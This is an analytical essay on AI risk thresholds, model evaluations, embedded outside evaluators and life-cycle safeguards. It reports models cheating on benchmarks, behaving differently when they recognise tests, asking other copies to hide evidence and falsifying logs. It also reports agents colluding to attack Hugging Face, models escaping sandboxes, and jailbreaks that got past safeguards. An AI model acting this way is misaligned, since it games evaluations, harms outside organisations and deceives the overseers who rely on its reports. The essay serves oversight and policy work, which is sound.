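In the invented example, there are 20 attacks a year and each success causes $100 million of harm, so a limit of $25 million on total harm allows a success rate of 1.25%. The capability threshold is whatever test result the experts associate with that rate, and a model that does better needs more safeguards. But if there are really 80 attacks a year, the same limit allows a success rate of only about 0.3%, which the criminals exceed without any model. Setting a capability threshold this way does not remove the uncertainty in the estimate.

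Setting thresholds early means debating what risk is acceptable before a company has a finished model and a launch date, which give it strong reasons to accept the risk. A threshold set a year earlier is harder to dismiss.

Koessler and colleagues also think a risk estimate may directly inform a decision, as long as it is only one of several considerations. If an estimate exceeds the limit, for example, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or let outsiders run more tests. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it gives companies many possible excuses. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too loose by arguing that the capability is very useful or the estimates are unreliable, and Koessler and colleagues accept both as possible reasons. Because the estimate does not settle the decision by itself, it will restrain the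 company only if someone outside the company sees it.

### Where to draw the line

Other industries provide precedents for such limits, but their numbers differ. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require companies to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

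Regulators have mostly copied one another's limits on an individual's risk of death, and one in a million per year is common. Their limits for accidents that kill many people at once differ much more. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. An AI regulator could find a precedent for almost any limit in that range.

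A limit also needs to specify which risks it covers and over what period. American regulators used to apply separate limits of 30 in a million to the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the overall level about the same. If an AI regulator set a separate limit of $25 million of expected harm for each of ten kinds of cyberattack, a model could add $24 million through each, or $240 million in total, without exceeding any limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months might suit companies' planning, but it would leave out a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

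Because any estimate may be wrong, they also advise a margin of safety, which means setting the limit below the risk that society would accept. The margin should be larger for severe or irreversible harms. If the regulator in the invented example halved its limit on added harm to $12.5 million, the model would still pass with 20 attacks a year, but it would fail above 25 instead of above 50.

Some regulators go further and treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. For Dutch nuclear plants, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident is one in 100,000 if it kills 10 people but one in 10 million if it kills 100, so a tenfold rise in deaths lowers the acceptable chance a hundredfold. A rule like this would suit pandemics and attacks on power grids better than plain expected harm, which treats a small chance of a catastrophe as equal to a steady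 stream of minor losses.

Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley put more weight on ruling some risks out. In their profile for developers, they want companies to set limits that prevent unacceptable risks, and to check those limits whenever they decide whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or release. They quote a NIST rule about stopping where catastrophic risks are present, which a company cannot satisfy simply by producing a lower estimate. But the company can argue about whether a risk is present, and that argument is difficult to settle without a number. They also want developers to keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure, which a system that relied only on numbers could easily leave out.

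*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by some of the same researchers, offers industry and governments principles and case studies for setting such limits. Murray and colleagues cite it to support their criticism that tests of single abilities miss how those abilities combine and how attackers behave. The GovAI and Berkeley approaches are more similar than their terminology suggests. Applying Berkeley's rule against unacceptable risk requires some way to recognise such a risk, and someone must still decide where acceptable risk ends when using GovAI's estimates.

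### The case against numbers

The lack of data is a strong objection to numerical estimates. Foundation models have caused few large accidents to count, attackers publish little about their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. A new kind of attack may have no baseline at all. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this today, an estimate that multiplies the current number of attackers by the help they get from AI will be zero, however large that help is.

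It will also take a long time to find out whether an estimate was right. In the invented example, if the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 18% without the model and 26% with it. Even with the model available, roughly three years out of four would pass without a successful attack, so it would take many years of records to tell the two situations apart.

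Assessors can break a scenario into steps and use data about the parts even when the whole event is rare. Near misses and small incidents also provide some evidence. This approach works reasonably well for ransomware, which is common and produces records of payments and insurance claims. It works much less well for an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes human control, which are the risks many people most want to limit. Numerical estimates deserve less trust in those cases, and limits should rely more on capability thresholds and safety margins.

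Critics also worry about false precision. A figure such as $102 million a year looks more exact than it is, and readers may remember it after they have forgotten the range. Murray and colleagues answer that writing down exact figures lets experts find out where they disagree. Two people may both rate a risk "medium-high", a rating used in IST's matrix, while one has 5 attacks a year in mind and the other has 80.

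That is a good defence of making estimates but a weaker one of reporting a single result. Telling a regulator that the model passes unless attacks exceed 50 a year would be more useful than saying it adds $10 million of harm, because the regulator could ask the police whether 50 is plausible. An average can also hide the worst outcomes, because a few very damaging attacks may account for much of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues accept that their method handles such cases poorly and suggest that decision-makers might prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

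A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies bring in outside assessors and have different people estimate different steps. An assessor asked only about the chance of obtaining materials for a biological weapon would find it harder to steer the final figure towards a particular decision. Regulators might also have to make their own estimates, which would take a lot of expertise.

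The hardest objection to setting limits is about who decides what is acceptable. Any limit involves weighing harms against benefits and making judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be when the facts are unclear. Maritime regulators once estimated the benefits of aviation from airlines' revenues and used the result to judge acceptable risk at sea. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery, and it would not show whether the people who benefit also bear the risk.

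But a company that declines to set a limit still makes these judgements, because releasing a model means accepting some level of risk on other people's behalf, usually without saying how much. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make that choice, and better incentives, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) similarly called for mandatory standards that regulators could enforce, including criteria for unacceptable risk.

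This is the right answer on legitimacy, but neither a regulator nor a company could make the estimate without information from the other. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

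## Testing models for evidence of risk

A capability threshold is useful only if someone can test whether a model has reached it. Developers and outside researchers have five main sources of evidence about what a model does, and none of them measures future harm directly. To estimate risk from a test result, an assessor has to make assumptions about who will use the model, what they will connect it to and which safeguards will hold.

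### Five sources of evidence

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Where the step to real harm can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks and a way to score them | A score | The tasks may not resemble real use, and the model may have found a way to cheat |
| Red teaming | People or programs trying to make a model or system do harm | Examples of failure | The examples do not show how often a failure will occur |
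| Human study | People doing a task with and without a model | A difference in performance | The participants may be unlike real attackers, and the models soon go out of date |
| Monitoring after release | Usage logs and reports of incidents | Cases of actual misuse or failure | Some harm has already happened, and downloaded copies leave no central log |
| Outside audit | The models, records and staff that a developer makes available | An independent view of the developer's claims | The auditor may not see what matters, or may not be free to publish it |

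Benchmarks are cheap to repeat, which makes them good for comparing models but not for checking a particular product, such as one bank's chatbot.

Red teaming suits failures that are too rare for a benchmark to catch. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one ordinary conversation out of 100,000. Someone who tries 10,000 ordinary conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure, yet if customers hold a million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times a day. Red teamers are more likely to find it because they try to provoke failures instead of sampling conversations at random. However, they learn that a failure is possible but not how common it will be, so their findings alone are not enough to calculate expected harm. They may also find nothing simply because they ran out of time.

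Human studies, such as the uplift trials in biology, come closest to measuring what a model adds, but they take months. Monitoring is the only one of the five methods that counts real events as they occur. It also needs testing, because it can miss things. In 2026, staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents for three weeks. They later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. They found previously unknown weaknesses at both companies.

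### The Ada Lovelace Institute's study

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on a literature review and interviews with people from model developers, evaluation companies, academic labs and civil society. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the study found that evaluations are useful but cannot establish on their own whether the products and services built on a model are safe. It recommends using evaluations alongside other forms of governance.

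That finding's reference to "products and services" is important because most tests examine a model before anyone has built it into either. The finding is also relevant to company policies that tie training and release decisions to test results. The study covers these policies in an appendix. Under such a policy, a developer may choose the test, run it, interpret the score and decide what follows.

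That dependence on developers remained two years later. According to Think Digital Partners (2026), another report from the institute, on AI in the British public sector, warned that many approaches to governance still relied on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure, and found limited evidence that current methods of checking AI systems work. Since 2024, though, some of the best tests have become too easy for the most capable models, and a few outside evaluators have gained much deeper access to developers.

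### When models outgrow a test

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced it, starts from the problem that the "real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". A regulator can learn little from a score of 70%, but can more easily understand how long the same work takes a person.

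METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's 50% time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model predicted to complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours. Such a model would fail half the four-hour tasks, so its horizon does not mean that it can work unsupervised for four hours.

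The method needs tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. Once a model completes most of those too, few tasks remain to show where its success rate falls to 50%, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The analyst's choices also start to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

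In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not get a figure it considers robust. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task ruled out, and METR detected this more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Counting those attempts as failures, which is METR's normal practice, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

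METR still concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on the developer's own figures, and an independent test is supposed to reduce that reliance.

Longer tasks would help, although someone would have to measure how long experts take on each one. Even then, the horizon would not be a general measure of ability. METR (2026) pointed out in January that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore reasonable evidence of how much a model could help someone with hacking, but poor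 evidence of how much it could help them in a laboratory.

### Models that recognise a test

Some tests measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its user, rather than what it can do. An extra weakness of these tests is that a model may recognise the test and behave differently. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has examined this problem with OpenAI. Their joint work includes a September 2025 stress test of training meant to prevent such covert behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that their work has shown that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. It also reports that, as a developer trains a model by rewarding high-scoring answers, the model can increasingly favour what the grader seems to prefer over what the user asked for.

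An invented example shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations it treats as real but in only 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test scenarios, the testers will measure a rate of about 1.1%. In ordinary use, where the model treats every situation as real, the rate would be 5%, nearly five times as high. Running more of the same tests would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

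METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. METR nevertheless found the model's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring, because the cheating was fairly obvious and OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had caught other incidents. This suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. OpenAI had also avoided penalising the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers, so the model had less reason to hide its intentions there.

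METR accepts that, by this argument, the next model may misbehave much less either because it is safer or because training has taught it to avoid detection. A test shortly before release cannot show which is true, because that requires access to the developer's internal systems and records.

### Tests that did harm

In July 2026, AI agents carried out a real attack on Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some running GPT-5.6 Sol and others an internal model, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked on joint projects. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two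 METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher carried out at OpenAI's offices.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the benchmark. They looked for a general way to get a passing score, and they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had reached their answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not built that check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In this case, the agents behaved worse because they knew they were in a test.

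In early coverage, the news site The Decoder gave a different motive, writing that OpenAI's agents had broken in to steal the benchmark's solutions. The difference matters for prevention, since locking away the answers would not have stopped agents trying to understand the scoring. The investigators' own account is also limited, because they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents had successfully falsified, though only on a small scale, so anyone who depends on logs to find misconduct has to allow for falsified entries.

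METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published 12 days before the agents started, mentioned the cheating and attempts by one copy of the model to have another conceal evidence. So some of the warning signs were known. But METR had measured how well the model did on tasks by itself, which could not show what hundreds of agents would do once they found each other.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude models also got onto the open internet from environments the company had supposedly sealed off, and then entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR has been investigating those breaches as well. It had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, though most of what outsiders know about such cases still comes from the companies themselves. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's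 attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Assessing models before release

The breaches of 2026 show that waiting until release to assess a model is too late, though many safety policies treat release as the moment when a model becomes dangerous to the public. A developer needs to assess a model before giving it tools and a network connection, and also needs to assess the test environment.

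METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. After the attack, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) made the case in more detail. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, and Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model in internal use might set up unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on company procedures that tests of the model alone cannot reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model and what staff do after an alarm.

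METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes investigating three questions. The first is what incidents a developer has had internally, and whether its training may be suppressing evidence of worse problems. The second is whether the developer's agents could do serious harm undetected. The third is how much AI is speeding up the development of further AI. METR also wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's investigation.

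These proposals would address what went wrong in July better than another benchmark would, but they are harder to carry out because the developer owns all the evidence.

### How outsiders can get access

The simplest arrangement is research access, in which a developer gives selected researchers more access than its customers get. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version without the usual guardrails and could read the model's full chain of thought. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

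A safe harbour would help researchers who have no such agreement. Under one, a developer promises not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing a model in good faith, provided they follow agreed rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately first. A wider range of people could then look for faults, including a company's critics, who would not need its invitation. But a safe harbour would not give them access to training records or unreleased models, so it could have done little to reveal the problems behind the July attack.

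Developers' consent to testing matters less when a model's weights are public. METR lists 15 reports on its model evaluations up to September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships with developers, and the other three, produced without any company involvement, covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

Embedded evaluators would examine a developer most closely, because they work inside the company and can follow a model through training, read internal records and talk to staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they test specific safety claims by the developer and publish what they find. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when it makes decisions.

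### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same with "employee-like access". The main difficulty in agreeing terms with the evaluators was publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quoted two people anonymously as saying that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

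Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out the terms, which are fairly strong. Six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted content.

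OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. The table compares them with Anthropic's arrangements.

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and practices | Six staff with employee-like access; no veto on findings |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
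| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
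| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but also publishes |

Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. When Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Three safety employees dismissed by OpenAI also said they feared it was retreating from its pledge. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded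 assessment exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing anything it learned from employees in those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is valuable because readers will at least know that something is missing. But the rule gives little protection to an employee who wants to report a problem, because it involves the employer first.

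Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and the questions they will study, but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. That seems fair. The evaluators will see training records and unreleased models, which they could rarely see in pre-release tests, but each will see only part of the company. Anthropic has come closer to its own pledge with METR, though not yet with its other evaluators.

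Both developers still choose their own evaluators, some of whom have other business with them. A public letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, asks for control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. It also says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's evaluation work, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

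METR takes no payment for its assessments, although it accepts free use of the models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. It still depends on developers' goodwill. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried not to invite comparisons of the participating companies' capabilities or safety. In its report on the July attack, METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from calling in investigators affected how it drafted and redacted the text, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite it back.

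## Safeguards at each stage of a model's life

In IST's second report, from June 2024, Kangeter divides a model's life into seven stages and gives measures against malicious use for each one. The technical measures change the model or the software around it. The policy measures give developers a reason to make such changes, or help the public and the police respond to abuse.

### The seven stages and their measures

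| Stage | Technical measures | Policy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and preprocessing | Checking and cleaning the data; privacy-preserving training | Disclosure of where large developers get their datasets |
| Model architecture | Privacy-preserving training | Security standards for leading labs; roundtables for vetted researchers; money or computing power for joint work on security; protection and rewards for whistleblowers |
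| Training and evaluation | Red teaming | Security audits and penetration tests; bug bounties; protection and rewards for whistleblowers |
| Deployment | Continuous monitoring for misuse; built-in detection of unusual activity | Protection and rewards for whistleblowers |
| Application | Limits on what products may use the model for; red teaming | Human oversight, especially in high-risk uses |
| User interaction | None | Prosecution under existing law |
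| Monitoring and maintenance | Continuous monitoring for misuse | Channels for reporting abuse; publicity for them; protection for people who report; regular reviews |

At the data stage, the developer removes suspicious items before training so they never affect the model. Disclosing the training data works more slowly. If outsiders can see that a developer trained its model on stolen medical records, for example, they can object, which gives the developer a reason to avoid such data next time.

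Few of the measures for the architecture stage, when developers design the model, have much to do with design. Security standards are meant to prevent the theft of closed models, and the roundtables spread good practice among leading labs, universities and American start-ups.

During training and evaluation, auditors check the computers that hold the model for weaknesses, and penetration testers try to break into those computers. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws, so someone who finds a way around a safeguard can earn money by reporting it instead of selling it to criminals. Red teamers look for ways to misuse the model itself, though their tests cannot show how common a failure will be.

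After deployment, monitoring software checks for signs of misuse, such as an account that imitates hundreds of different voices in a day, and alerts the developer. Developers can also forbid certain kinds of product in their terms, and app stores can refuse to carry them. Kangeter classes these limits as technical, although they are contract terms. For the user interaction stage, he suggests only prosecution, preferably under existing law because the police can use it at once. He does not mention labelling synthetic speech or images as synthetic within the product, an obvious technical measure for that stage.

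### Acting before the misuse

Malicious use happens downstream, but a developer can prevent some of it upstream by removing the ability it depends on. Honest users then lose that ability too. A speech model that cannot imitate a particular person can't help a thief impersonate someone, but it also can't help a patient who is losing her voice and wants to keep a copy. Downstream measures can treat those two people differently if the developer can see who is asking and why.

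Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot see how people use it, so monitoring and limits on use largely fail. For open models, Kangeter therefore places more emphasis on upstream measures, such as careful data collection, red teaming before release and openness about how the developer built the model.

Some upstream measures are easy to undo. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, made this point in joint comments to NIST with Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. The comments cite research showing that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, even when the person doing it uses harmless data and doesn't intend to remove them. This can also happen to closed models if their developers offer fine-tuning through an API. Some ordinary ways of writing prompts can weaken safeguards too. Researchers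 have begun to build safeguards that survive such changes, but that work was at an early stage when CDT and Data & Society wrote.

For an open model, it matters whether a safeguard keeps a dangerous ability out of the model or only trains the model not to use it. Red teaming helps only if the developer acts on the results before release, by retraining the model or deciding not to publish it.

### One voice-cloning fraud, closed and open

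Kangeter describes a mother in Arizona who received a ransom call that sounded like her daughter, who was actually safe. The table follows an invented fraud of this kind, committed with a model that can copy a voice from a short recording. In one version the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and in the other it has published the weights.

| Stage | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
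| Data collection | The developer leaves out recordings of people who did not consent, though the model may still learn to copy voices from the rest | The same, but the criminal can fine-tune a copy on the daughter's voice |
| Architecture | Security standards make the model harder to steal | The criminal can simply download it |
| Training and evaluation | Red teamers find that the model will copy a stranger's voice, and the developer adds a consent check | The criminal runs the model without the check |
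| Deployment | Monitoring may flag an account that copies many voices | The developer sees nothing |
| Application | The developer can cut off a product built for fake calls | An app store can reject the product, but the criminal doesn't need a store |
| User interaction | Police can ask the developer for account records | Police have to trace the call or the money |
| Monitoring and maintenance | After the mother reports the call, the developer can close the account | Her report may help the police and warn others, but there is no account to close |

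The closed model gives the developer several chances to stop the fraud, but none is certain to work. A criminal who copies one voice for one call looks much like any other customer, so monitoring works better against gangs that operate at scale. With the open model, stopping the fraud depends almost entirely on what the developer did before release. After that, the job falls to the police and others outside the AI industry.

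Human oversight would not help in either version, because the person overseeing the model is the criminal. It protects against systems that do harm by themselves, or against dishonest customers whose requests an honest employee must approve. Kangeter's list also includes no tasks for banks or telephone companies, although a bank that delays an unusual transfer protects the mother whichever model the criminal used.

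### What supports the measures

Kangeter gives a one-line reason for each measure but no evidence that any of them reduces misuse. His 24 entries contain only 19 different measures, although he says that IST avoids "superficial or redundant measures". Whistleblower protection appears three times in almost the same words, and privacy-preserving training, red teaming and continuous monitoring each appear twice. Repeating red teaming makes sense because a product can fail in ways that the underlying model does not. There is less reason to repeat whistleblower protection, which covers a whole organisation and which employees need whatever stage the model has reached.

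The privacy-preserving techniques have the weakest connection to malicious use. In federated learning, the training data stays on many separate devices or servers, which send back only changes to the model. Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Both can protect people whose records a developer trains on, but neither stops a criminal from using the finished model to imitate someone. Kangeter recommends checking and cleaning the data at the same stage, which federated learning may make harder because the developer never sees the data.

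*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, provided stronger evidence for data filtering in 2025. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of some of them. The filtered models knew much less about topics related to biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after training.

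Open-weight models need this kind of durability. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or a search tool found it, so filtering protects less well when a model is connected to the internet. Filtering is also likely to work less well against fraud than against biological weapons. Dangerous biological information is concentrated in certain documents that a developer can find and remove, but a model can learn to write persuasively from almost any text.

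Filtering can also have side effects. CDT and Data & Society point to research in which automated filters disproportionately removed images of LGBTQ+ people. A developer should therefore check whether its filter has removed the dangerous material and what else it has removed.

The evidence on monitoring is more mixed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had caught a group it linked to the Chinese state using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It closed the group's accounts and warned the victims, which it could not have done if the attackers had been running a downloaded model. But by then the attackers had got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to do legitimate security testing, and had broken into a few of their targets. This case shows that monitoring can catch a serious attack, but not what share of attacks it catches.

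The effect of filters that block requests and answers as they happen is easier to measure. In Anthropic's own tests, published in early 2025, filters called "constitutional classifiers" reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing the computing power needed to run the model by about 24%. However, the attempts were artificial, and real attackers can keep changing their methods until one works.

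### Protecting the weights from theft

If someone steals a closed model's weights, they can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot stop them by closing their account. Kangeter deals with theft mainly through a short entry calling for "robust security standards". The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

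| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers who take easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
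| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Level 3 should stop attackers like the ransomware gang that Murray and colleagues modelled, which had about ten people and $1 million. The recommended defences include keeping fewer copies of the weights, limiting which people and programs can read them, and preparing for dishonest employees. Nevo and colleagues did not think any developer could reach level 5 with the methods available at the time. IST now has an SL5 Task Force, named after that level, which works on how developers could reach it.

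Each level is defined by the attackers the developer has to keep out, which makes the levels more useful than a general demand for good security. The definitions do not determine which level a particular model needs, because that depends on how much more harm a thief could do with it than with models already available for download. A developer that publishes its weights does not need to protect them from theft after release, but it does need some protection beforehand if it wants to decide for itself whether to publish them.

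Most of these defences assume that the attacker is a person. In its March 2025 letter to NIST, *Comments on NIST AI 800-1*, the Institute for Security and Technology asked the agency to consider that a model could itself be an insider threat. For example, AI agents with permission to work inside a company might drift from their task, and perhaps cooperate with other agents to get around controls. About 16 months later, OpenAI's agents did something similar when they worked together on the attack on Hugging Face. They did not take any weights, but the case shows why a company that guards against outsiders also has to limit what its own models can access.

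### What IST and others asked NIST to change

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as AI 800-1, was the first draft of voluntary US guidelines on many of these safeguards. A dual-use model has both legitimate and dangerous uses. CDT, Data & Society and a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), commented on that draft. IST's letter concerned the second draft (2025), so some differences between the responses reflect changes that NIST had already made.

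The respondents disagreed about how strictly to order the work by stage. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* asked NIST to arrange its seven objectives by stage, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The second draft described a life cycle whose stages could overlap and did not have to come in order. IST objected that this makes it harder to match a measure to a stage, and proposed seven stages of its own. CDT and Data & Society had argued for less rigidity, saying that a developer cannot sensibly decide how much risk to accept before it knows what the model can do, which safeguards work and what benefits the model might bring.

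A fixed sequence of stages is useful for assigning tasks, but CDT and Data & Society are right that decisions don't follow one. For example, if red teamers find that a nearly finished model is good at cloning voices, the developer may have to go back and change the training data. Many safeguards also belong to more than one stage, as the repeated entries in IST's own list show.

The respondents also identified different gaps. CDT and Data & Society objected most strongly to the first draft's exclusion of bias, discrimination and invented facts. They argued that people can misuse a model specifically to discriminate, and that other kinds of misuse harm some groups more than others, since sexual deepfakes mostly target women. They wanted developers to consult people who know the victims and the social setting, and to include such people on red teams. A red team made up only of specialists in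 complex cyberattacks, for example, might overlook simple phishing. Red teamers should also know the common jailbreaks and test the model with the same filters and tools it will have when deployed.

CDT and Data & Society also feared that developers would read the draft as forbidding the release of any model with a risk they could not fix, even if its benefits outweighed the risk or a deployer could manage it. This concern matters most for open-weight models, because their developers have fewer safeguards available. The two organisations recognised that counting benefits gives companies an easy excuse for releasing risky models, so they asked for developers to document how they weigh risks, benefits and costs. That would help outsiders spot a weak justification only if the developer published the document.

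IAPS focused on theft and on what happens after release, and asked for more detailed guidance on both. It wanted a separate objective for responding to misuse, which the first draft had combined with collecting information about misuse. It also asked for models to be tested both alone and with other software and tools attached. That request looks well judged because the models in the 2026 break-ins did their damage through their tools and connections.

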